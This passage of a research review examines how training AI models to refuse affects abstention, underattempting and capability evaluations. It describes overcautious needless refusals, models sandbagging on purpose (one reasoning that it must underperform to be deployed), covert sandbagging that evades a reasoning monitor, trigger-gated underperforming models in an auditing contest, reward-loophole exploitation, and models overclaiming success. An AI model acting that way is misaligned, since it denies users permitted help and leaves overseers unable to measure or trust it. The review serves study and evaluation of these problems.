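Schulz then trained every copy on a new version of the game with different answer symbols, using each of the four possible sequences as the target in separate runs. The copies with control improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points of expected reward after costs. The advantage was 3.02 points with eight newly trained starting models and 3.90 points with Qwen3-1.7B.

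Schulz added reference copies that received no rewards in the first game, to find out whether having control helped one copy or lacking it harmed the other.

| Comparison | Difference in improvement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With control, compared with yoked | 3.24 | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| With control, compared with no rewards | 3.81 | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked, compared with no rewards | 0.56 | −0.22 to 1.50 |

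The yoked copies learned about as fast as those without rewards, so the gap is mostly a benefit of control. This fits the revised account of the dog experiments better than the original one. But the yoked dogs did worse than dogs that had never received shocks, whereas the yoked copies showed no clear harm. The yoked copies also reached the same near-maximum final performance as their partners within 16 updates.

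Much of the benefit came from practice. Copies trained to imitate the answers of a copy that had control, but not given its rewards, improved 3.35 points more than the reference copies.

The second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards. One copy was rewarded only after "B, then A", and the other was rewarded on games chosen without regard to the answers. In every pair, the first copy was later faster to learn a different task, which had three choices at each of three steps. Its average advantage was 8.67 points.

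Even so, control may not be the cause. Rewards that always follow the same answer push the model in one direction, while randomly placed rewards push it in many. Schulz leaves open whether consistent training of any kind would give the same benefit. The second experiment also had no reference copies, so we can't tell how much of the gap was benefit and how much was harm.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about refusal training is that the game offered no way to decline. Uncontrollable rewards did little damage to later learning over a short period of training, but the experiment does not show whether a model would stop attempting tasks.

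### Refusing is a form of control

The training that Guan and colleagues used deducts one point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. If the model solves a puzzle with probability p, it receives the penalty with probability 1 − p when it attempts the puzzle and with probability 0 when it refuses. These probabilities differ whenever p is below 1, so the model has control over the penalty by Maier and Seligman's definition. When it can never solve a puzzle, it can still avoid the penalty every time by refusing, although it has no control over success.

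Ordinary reinforcement learning is closer to inescapable shock when a model can't solve a puzzle and every reply earns −1. But because the rewards are all equal, the model learns nothing from them, including that its efforts are futile.

Supervised fine-tuning on "I can't" fits the comparison no better, because the model imitates text and receives no reward. The closest case to a learned belief is Wu and colleagues' training on reactions that express incapability, but it also involved no failures or rewards.

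Lee compared a chatbot's refusals to learned helplessness and says such models learn that "behaviors that violate safety policies will not be rewarded." Under that rule, the reward depends on what the model does, whereas a helpless animal has learned that the outcome doesn't depend on what it does.

A less famous experiment, which Maier published in 1970 and the 1976 review describes, is a better match. One group of dogs could end a shock only by holding almost perfectly still, with panels a quarter of an inch from their heads. In the box, where they had to jump, they all learned to do so, though slowly. Of the dogs that had received the same shocks without control, half never learned in 12 days of testing. The first group had learned that keeping still ends the shock, which is much like what refusal training teaches a model.

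As in learned helplessness, a model can keep giving up after success becomes possible. Che and colleagues found a model that kept refusing questions it could still answer. But this can happen without the model believing that trying is useless. When Maier's dogs held still in the new box, the shock continued, which gave them a reason to try something else. A model that refuses keeps receiving its usual 0 points and gets no feedback on what an answer would have scored. Rewarded passivity could therefore last longer in a model than it did in the dogs.

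### Telling the two lessons apart

Counting refusals can't show whether a model has learned that trying is useless or that refusing is rewarded. A forced-answer test isn't enough either, because it measures whether the model can solve a task, not the model's estimate of its chance of success.

A better test is to raise the reward for a right answer. A model that predicts it would succeed fairly often, but has come to favour refusing, should then try more often. The change should have much less effect on a model that predicts it would almost always fail, because a larger reward for success adds little to the expected reward for trying when the chance of success is close to zero.

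Suppose two models can each solve a task 70% of the time, but both decline it. The first estimates its chances correctly but adds one point to the value of refusing. The second adds nothing to that value but estimates its chances at only 20%. A wrong answer loses one point. The table shows each model's estimate of how much better or worse answering is than refusing.

| Points for a right answer | Favours refusing | Expects to fail |
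|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 (declines) | −0.6 (declines) |
| 2 | +0.1 (answers) | −0.4 (declines) |
| 5 | +2.2 (answers) | +0.2 (answers) |

The models behave identically under the original scoring but differently when the prize is doubled. Similar methods already work with people. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025) used people's choices to estimate how likely they thought a costly action was to prevent a bad outcome, and found similar estimates across two tasks.

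Developers could state the new scores in the prompt. If a model ignores them and keeps refusing, it might be refusing out of habit, which would be a third explanation. Baratta and colleagues similarly distinguish animals' habits, which continue after their result loses its value, from goal-directed actions, which then become less common.

If the model ignores stated scores, developers can train it briefly on a new task with refusals blocked and measure how fast it improves. A model that has only learned that refusing is rewarded should improve about as fast as a copy that had similar training without refusals. Slower improvement would be more like the behavior of the yoked dogs, which often failed to learn from a successful jump. But it wouldn't prove that the model expects to fail, because Schulz's results show that other differences in earlier training can also change how fast a model learns.

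## Do refusal rates hold on unfamiliar tasks?

Refusal rates usually do not hold on unfamiliar tasks. A model that declines at the right times on its training tasks may decline too rarely or too often on others. The supervised baseline that Guan and colleagues trained on Countdown puzzles shifted towards refusing, and declined more than 90% of Sudoku puzzles. Most of the studies below found a shift towards answering.

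### What the rule has learned to notice

Suppose a model trains on Countdown puzzles and usually fails those with eight numbers. It can earn a good reward by declining whenever the list is long, without estimating its chance of success. On a new kind of task, the same rule would make it decline long lists even if they were easy and guess on short lists even if they were hard.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) gave an early demonstration of the problem. It trained BERT, an older language model, to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, then mixed in questions from other collections, including news and trivia questions. The standard rule was to answer whenever the model's best answer had a probability above a fixed cut-off. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but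 only 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. At λ = 1, the model should answer the familiar question and decline the unfamiliar one, but a fixed cut-off treats them the same because both answers have the same probability.

Declining every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, because the model still got 40% to 48% of them right in four of the five other collections. So Kamath and colleagues trained a small second program to predict whether each answer was right. The program used the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. The table shows how many questions the model could answer under each rule while getting 80% of those answers right.

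| Rule for answering | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 48% |
| Predictor trained on familiar questions | 54% |
| Predictor also trained on one other collection | 56% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 75% |

Passage length was one of the predictor's most useful clues, and removing it lowered the 56% to 52%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but typical length also differs between collections, so length is also a clue to which collection a question came from. A rule that relies on length could fail on a new collection with passages of familiar length but harder questions.

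Kamath and colleagues also found that recognising an unanswerable question is a different skill from recognising a question the model will get wrong. Training the model on unanswerable questions hardly improved its ability to withhold wrong answers. Most of the later studies used unanswerable questions, so they come closer to testing whether a model can say "this cannot be done" than whether it can say "I can't".

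### Training in reasoning weakens abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training or leave out essential information. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything except the final question. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

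To isolate the effect of reasoning training, one study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics and science, which their training emphasised. Giving one of them more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

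The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer, so they may have noticed that something was missing but learned to answer anyway. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics. Every prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, but the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else favoured guessing. Training cut refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases.

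The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Each pair in the table gives the percentage after ordinary training, then the percentage after training with this mixture. The last column averages five tests.

| | Unanswerable mathematics declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Answerable mathematics right |
|---|---|---|---|
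| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 34 → 32 |

Refusals learned from mathematics carried over strongly to factual questions in three of the models. But the factual test contains only unanswerable questions, such as "Where are all aliens located?" Like the test of robot planners, it therefore can't distinguish a model with good judgment from one that declines everything.

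The small losses in mathematics are also hard to interpret. The 1.5B model lost about as much accuracy as the others but barely learned to decline, so needless refusals probably don't explain the whole loss. The training labels were also imperfect, since about 13% of the altered problems Shi and colleagues sampled failed their check. If some of those still had answers, the training rewarded "I don't know" on problems the model could have solved.

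### Abstention learned from questions about dates

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers depend on time, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The right reply is "No Answer", because her marriage had ended in divorce in 1965. They trained models on TimeQA, a set of such questions with supporting documents, then tested the models on other subjects.

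The table shows results on SQuAD, a reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions. All the training used the easier half of TimeQA.

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 193 | 19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

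On the easier TimeQA questions used for training, reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than supervised fine-tuning. But it almost eliminated abstention on SQuAD, and the results on two multiple-choice tests were similar. A model that abstains well on its training task therefore may not abstain on other tasks.

After fine-tuning, the smaller model declined less often than before, while the larger one declined far more often, including on over 300 additional answerable questions. The same data can make one model overconfident and another cautious, depending partly on how each behaved beforehand.

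The reward helps to explain why reinforcement learning favoured answering. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, a fully correct answer earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned something in between 0 and 2. Suppose the model can't tell which questions are answerable. If a share u of them is unanswerable, and answering an answerable question earns R points on average, then always answering earns (1 − u) × R and always declining earns u. Answering is better when

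R > u / (1 − u).

Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so R had to exceed just 0.14. The untrained 1.5B model's R was about 0.2. When 50% of the questions were unanswerable, the model ended up always abstaining. With the same reward, R would have to exceed 1 in that case, far more than an untrained model could earn. The mix of training questions can therefore determine how often a model declines, even if the model learns nothing about which questions to decline.

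### Refusals that carried over

Liang, Zhai and Kang had more success in *Abstain-R1* (2026). They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples from many subjects, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On the unanswerable ones, the model received 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable problems, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

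This reward trains the model to recognise flawed questions, but it also discourages capability refusals, because a model that can't solve an answerable problem scores better by guessing than by saying so.

The table gives percentages for two tests. Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the fine-tuning examples, while Abstain-QA was new to the model.

| | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
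|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstain-Test**, original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| **Abstain-QA**, original model | 52.9 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| Abstain-R1 | 53.3 | 16.8 | 40.1 |

On the new test, the model's refusal rate rose 10 points on unanswerable questions and only 1.5 points on answerable ones, with no loss of accuracy. The training transferred, but the effect was much smaller than the 59-point gain on the familiar test.

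The loss of right answers looks larger when Abstain-R1 is compared with the version trained without unanswerable questions. On Abstain-Test, Abstain-R1 declined 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions and got 10 points fewer right, so roughly half of the extra refusals seem to have replaced right answers. At λ = 1, the two versions still score about the same on the answerable questions (34.8 and 35.5 points per 100). With a milder penalty, the extra refusals would count as underattempting.

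The penalty for declining answerable problems reduced unnecessary refusals. Without it, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions and got only 46.1% right, fewer than the original model did.

Arora and colleagues found signs of transfer in a model trained only on mathematics. The training problems came with instructions that ranged from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590.

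F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. A model that refuses too much can still score fairly well. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question scores 0.667. The rise in F1 could therefore partly reflect more refusals overall, and the effect of the instructions varied between datasets. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction learned on mathematics can change how often a model declines questions about history or medicine.

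A rule for declining tasks may carry over better to unfamiliar ones if it depends on evidence about the answers themselves. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, had a model write 64 programs for each task and ran them on tests the model had also written. If too few of the programs behaved alike, the system declined the task. The researchers chose the cut-offs on one set of Python problems, MBPP, and applied them to another, HumanEval.

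For three of the four models, the best version of the rule had nearly the same F1 score as it did with cut-offs chosen on HumanEval itself. But for Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41%. Most of the tasks it declined were worth trying, given how often it could have solved them. HumanEval has only 164 problems and this model failed few of them, so chance may account for part of the drop.

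### When the model changes

Like refusal labels, learned refusals can become outdated as a model improves. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time and learns to decline it, which is the right choice at λ = 1. If later training enables it to solve 70% of these problems but it still declines them, users will see no improvement.

Two studies tracked abstention through successive stages of training, and both found that it weakened in the later stages. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred replies improved abstention on most types of unanswerable question. The exception was questions with missing details, where abstention dropped sharply during fine-tuning. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, then reduced abstention.

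Arora and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter model through about 1,000 steps of mathematics training, using a comparison method in which the reward for declining rose with the model's success rate. Refusals increased to roughly 30% of attempts, then suddenly fell below 0.5% around step 850, even though about 57% of the model's attempts were failing near the end. A refusal rate measured partway through training can therefore be a poor predictor of how often the finished model will refuse.

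Neither study checked whether a model keeps declining tasks it has since learned to do. Checking this would require a test that forces each successive version to answer.

### Cut-offs that miss their promised error rate

Some systems use a separate cut-off to decide whether to answer, and developers choose it in a way that gives a statistical guarantee on the error rate. They take a set of questions with known answers and estimate how likely the model is to get each one wrong. They then try cut-offs from the strictest to the most lenient, calculating an upper limit on the error rate among the answers each would allow. They keep the last cut-off before that limit first exceeds the target. If new questions resemble the old ones, the error rate stays within the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

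In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when refusal rates don't hold on unfamiliar tasks. Their models chose from lists of options, such as which of 77 banking requests a customer was making. The researchers set a target error rate of at most 10% and tested three trained versions of each model on nine changed sets of questions.

When the cut-off depended only on the model's highest probability, Qwen3-0.6B's error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests and averaged 16%. The larger Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 5 tests. A score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities reduced these counts to 5 and 3. One likely reason is that a given probability means something different with 77 options than with two. On the banking requests and a set of financial news topics, no cut-off could have helped much, because 30% to 60%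 of the smaller model's most confident answers were wrong.

With a stricter target of 5%, cut-offs chosen only on familiar questions failed in the opposite way: the system never exceeded the target, but only because it answered almost nothing. In most runs no cut-off passed the test, so the system declined every question.

Another approach, treating unfamiliar questions as riskier, raised the number of missed tests across three targets from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and some familiar-looking ones were hard.

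Even with the better cut-offs, the system withheld many right answers. At the 10% target, the smaller model's first choice was right on 64.2% of the changed questions, but the system answered only 37.9% of those questions, so it must have withheld at least 26 right answers per 100 questions.

### Direction of drift, and what each study measured

| Study and method | Training tasks | Test tasks | Direction of drift | Lost right answers measured? |
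|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, fixed cut-off | Questions on Wikipedia passages | Five other question sets | Towards answering | Yes |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, reasoning training | Mainly reasoning problems | 20 datasets with unanswerable questions | Towards answering | No, mainly refusals |
| Shi and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning | Competition mathematics | Unanswerable mathematics and factual questions | Towards answering | No, only refusals |
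| Shi and colleagues, with 10% unanswerable problems | Competition mathematics | The same | Towards declining | Indirectly, on mathematics only |
| Zhou and colleagues (dates), reinforcement learning | Questions about dates | Reading and multiple choice | Towards answering | No, only refusals |
| Zhou and colleagues (dates), fine-tuning | Questions about dates | Reading | Depended on the model | No, only refusals |
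| Liang and colleagues, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Mixed subjects, then mathematics | Abstain-QA | Towards declining, mostly where justified | Indirectly, through accuracy |
| Arora and colleagues, cautious instructions | Mathematics | AbstentionBench | Towards declining | Not on AbstentionBench |
| Zhou and colleagues (code), agreement between programs | MBPP | HumanEval | Small, except for needless refusals in one model | Yes, as needless refusals |
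| Saeed and colleagues, cut-off with a guarantee | Four familiar tasks and two others | Nine changed question sets | Towards answering at a 10% target, towards declining at 5% | Yes |

The studies with a separate cut-off could measure lost answers most directly, because the model still produces an answer when the system withholds it. When the model itself says "I don't know", researchers have to force it to answer or compare it with a version that did not learn to refuse. Liang and colleagues made such a comparison on Abstain-Test.

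## How can underattempting be told apart from sandbagging?

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance, especially on tests of what a model can do. Sandbagging and underattempting both leave a model's score below its ability, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Evaluators can often recover the lost performance by changing the test conditions, but finding out why the model underperformed is much harder.

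*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) traces the term "sandbagging" to a 2024 paper by van der Weij and colleagues. They told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, although it gave the correct answers under other instructions. In a different study, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

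OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on evaluations". In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith also include everyday work, describing sandbagging as "intentionally providing a lower-quality response" while implying that this is the best the model can do.

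Both definitions of sandbagging require a purpose, and underattempting has none. A model that learned to say "I can't" from relabelled failures gains nothing from a low score, so it should be as likely to decline a user's question as an examiner's.

Underattempting and sandbagging can still lower a score by the same amount. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A model that said "I can't" to about 19% of the questions it could answer would get the same score. The answers would look different, but a program that gives no points for refusals or wrong answers would not record the difference.

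### How refusals distort tests of dangerous ability

Companies use tests for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model that hides its abilities could be released to the public with too few safeguards. The same could happen with a model that underattempts, so a developer that trains on refusals could unintentionally weaken its own safety tests.

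The size of the problem depends on how evaluators score refusals, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) finds that tests of persuasion follow no common rule. Counting refusals as zero measures how the model performs as people will use it, while leaving them out measures how it performs on the tasks it doesn't refuse. OpenAI reports a third score, which counts refusals as right answers, as an upper limit on ability. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on four biology tests, in percent. The "left out" column is calculated from the two scores that OpenAI published, and the thresholds come from experts' results.

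| | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Hands-on lab knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The scoring rule changes the verdict only for hands-on lab knowledge. That test has 60 questions with four options each, and the gap between 63.3% and 90% is 16 questions. The model would have to get 10 of those 16 right to reach the threshold, and random guessing would give it about 4. Requiring the model to answer all 16 would show whether it reaches the threshold.

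Counting refusals as right makes sense when a model says "I won't", because it may well know the answer, but it works badly when a model says "I can't". After CaRL training, which nearly eliminated wrong answers, Guan and colleagues' 8B model would score 61% on Countdown if refusals counted as wrong, 97% if evaluators left them out and 98% if they counted as right. The same model solved 64% with standard training, when it refused almost nothing, so 61% is by far the most accurate measure of its ability.

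Evaluators therefore need to know which kind of refusal they are seeing. For its most severe biological risks, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safety refusals. The two versions did about equally well. On predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35. On predicting which cells a virus can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. But a helpful-only model could still say "I can't" if its training had included relabelled failures.

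### Forcing an answer

The table shows what each kind of model should do under three tests. The "underattempts" column is a prediction, since none of the studies below applied these tests to a model trained on refusals.

| | Lacks the ability | Underattempts | Sandbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to choose one of the options | Scores near chance | Scores above chance | Sometimes scores below chance |
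| Trains briefly on a correct example | Changes little | Improves | Improves |
| Gets the same question with and without signs of a test | Does equally well | Does equally well | Does worse with signs of a test |

The first test comes from clinical psychology, where it helps to identify people who exaggerate their symptoms. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who doesn't know the answers will score at chance, so anyone who scores well below chance must know many of the answers to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get 25 right on average, and will get 17 or fewer right less than 5% of the time.

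A model that has only learned to refuse has not learned to avoid the right answer. If it is forced to choose an answer, it should do well on the questions it could answer all along, as the collapsed models did when Che and colleagues forced them to choose.

A score below chance is strong evidence that a model is avoiding correct answers, but a score at or above chance doesn't rule this out. Small models instructed to underperform did not score below chance in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). One of them, Llama-3-8B, mostly chose answers by their position in the list.

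Sampling a model repeatedly on the same question, as Mohamadi and colleagues did with their logic puzzles, can point to needless refusals if the model declines only on some runs. This is less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a model can underperform in the same way every time.

### Recovering ability with a single example

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested several detection methods in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The trigger let the researchers confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three models were harmless. The second team had to work out which models were underperforming, first without training them and then with training allowed. The table shows the probability of sandbagging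 that the second team gave each model.

| | What the model was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The mistake most relevant to capability refusals was its classification of a model called Yew. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was. The team therefore expected it to do better and read its failures as suspicious, when it couldn't do the tasks.

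The most effective method, which exposed Cedar, was to train a model on a single correct solution to a test question and measure how much its score rose. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but a later check showed that Oak would have gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks.

A gain doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, though. The hidden trigger raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain came from something else. The harmless Baobab also gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish elicitation (recovering a model's full ability) from detection (establishing that it was sandbagging), and they recommend this kind of training for elicitation.

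That helps in measuring underattempting, where a model's ability matters more than its motive. The contest also resembles underattempting more than its name suggests, because Cedar and Oak had no aim of their own. Direct training gave them a habit of doing worse, much as refusal training can give a model a habit of declining.

Training Cedar and Oak not to refuse recovered none of their lost performance, as both mostly made mistakes instead of refusing. This training should work better on a model that says "I can't", although nobody in the contest tried it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training against explicit refusals could itself produce hidden underperformance. A developer that trains a model to stop saying "I can't" should therefore check that the model also gives more right answers.

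Another method adds random noise to a model's weights. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that a model of limited ability should get gradually worse, while a sandbagging model often improves at first because the noise disrupts its underperformance. But noise might disrupt a refusal habit in the same way. Taylor and colleagues got ambiguous results from a similar method and suspect it may detect any ability that ordinary testing fails to bring out, whatever the cause.

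### Looking for a motive

Comparing a model's performance in test-like and ordinary settings comes closest to testing for a motive. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which some prompts contained only the task and others presented the same task as part of a fictional assessment of dangerous abilities. Worse performance in the second setting suggests that the model is responding to signs of a test.

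The questions must be the same in both settings, because a refusal habit can depend on their length, format or subject. A model might therefore decline more often on a formal exam than in ordinary conversation without recognising either as a test. The ordinary setting also has to be convincing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and 50.6% at the highest.

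Asking a model whether it sandbags is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly answered yes to 3 of them and Llama-3.1-8B to 6, though three other models made no such mistakes.

A model's written reasoning can reveal a motive, as in the mathematics example, but it doesn't always. OpenAI told two models to sandbag on the WMDP benchmark without being detected, and had an automated monitor read their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the sandbagged answers from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Because the models were told to sandbag, the experiment doesn't show that Astra does so on its own.

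Reports of finding no sandbagging are therefore only weak reassurance. Anthropic found none when it monitored Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that GPT-6 Astra sandbags on safety work it doesn't like, the news site Transformer reported. The UK AI Security Institute, however, found no sabotage of safety research in tests that didn't prompt the model to attempt it.

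### Is a mistaken "I can't" dishonest?

"I can't solve this" is false if the model could have solved the task, even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between being calibrated, which means conveying exactly as much confidence as one has, and being non-deceptive, which means never trying to create a false impression. A model that says "I can't" out of habit may be miscalibrated without being deceptive, while one that says it to look weaker is both miscalibrated and deceptive.

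Under their rules on declining, Claude may refuse without giving its reasons, but it should be a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping. It should also behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and avoid "secretly withholding full effort" on tasks it has been directed to do. If a model knows it can answer, saying "I won't answer this" meets these rules, but saying "I can't" gives the user a false reason for the refusal.

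A habit of refusing breaks none of the rules about secrecy, but needless refusals make a model less useful, whatever their cause. The constitution says that being too cautious is as real a risk as being harmful, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, aims for models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers".

### The case for worrying more about overclaiming

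Current models more often exaggerate what they have done than understate what they can do. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and false claims of success as typical examples of its models' minor misbehaviour, which fits the earlier evidence that models attempt too much. On this view, training models to say "I can't" corrects the larger error, and the risk that they will hide abilities is secondary.

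That argument is strong where people rely on a model's own account of its work. It matters less for a test with an answer key, because a confident wrong answer scores no higher than a hesitant one. But guessing can raise the score on such a test, and a model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too high may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but a score that is too low may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without enough of them. So evaluators have reason to force an answer to every question the model declined, even if needless refusals are much rarer than overclaiming.

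## Which training designs keep honest refusals without losing attempts?

The most promising designs either make the model attempt every task during training or give extra weight to its rare successes. They avoid the largest losses of right answers caused by simply rewarding refusals, but they still lose some. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results can't be ranked.

### Answer everything and report a confidence

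One design removes refusal from training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Once the model is in use, a separate rule withholds any answer with q below the answering threshold, λ/(1+λ).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known version, RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The squared terms are the Brier score, a penalty for the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the model is right with probability p, the average penalty is

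p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is smallest when q equals p, so the model earns the most by reporting honestly. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards like RLCR's score the model at many answering thresholds at once. A reported confidence of 0.7 counts as answering at every threshold below 0.7 and abstaining at every higher one. Averaging the usual scores of +1, 0 and −λ over all thresholds t, with weight 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. Developers therefore don't have to choose λ before training and can change it later without retraining.

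This design also avoids a problem that Che and colleagues found in training with a refusal option, where the push towards answering faded as the model refused more. In this design, the push on the reported confidence is 2(p − q), where p is the model's chance of being right and q is the confidence it reports. If the model reports zero confidence on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the push is 1.9, close to its maximum of 2.

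### Why correctness needs the larger weight

Scoring only the confidence report would give the model a new way to give up. Che and colleagues therefore add α points for a right answer, making the total score α (if right) + 1 − the Brier penalty. A model that reports its confidence honestly then earns, on average,

αp + 1 − p + p².

| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
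| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With α = 0, a model scores 0.79 on questions it gets right 30% of the time. It could score 1 by answering all of them wrong and reporting zero confidence, which is effectively a refusal.

The slope of the average score with respect to accuracy p is α − 1 + 2p. If α = 1, the slope is zero at p = 0, so a model that always fails has no incentive to start improving. If α is above 1, higher accuracy always raises the average score.

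RLCR gives the two parts of its reward equal weight, which corresponds to α = 1. Tan and colleagues consider this safe because a model can never gain by answering worse. Che and colleagues also require the reward to rise as the chance of success increases from zero. The difference matters for hard questions, since a 10% chance of success adds only 0.01 points at α = 1 but 0.11 at α = 2.

A logarithmic penalty would be worse than the Brier score. It adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence would average −0.07, but a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence would score higher, close to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this loophole as the reason RLCR uses the Brier score. Tan and colleagues found that models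 trained on ordinary question sets sometimes exploit such loopholes.

### What confidence training achieved

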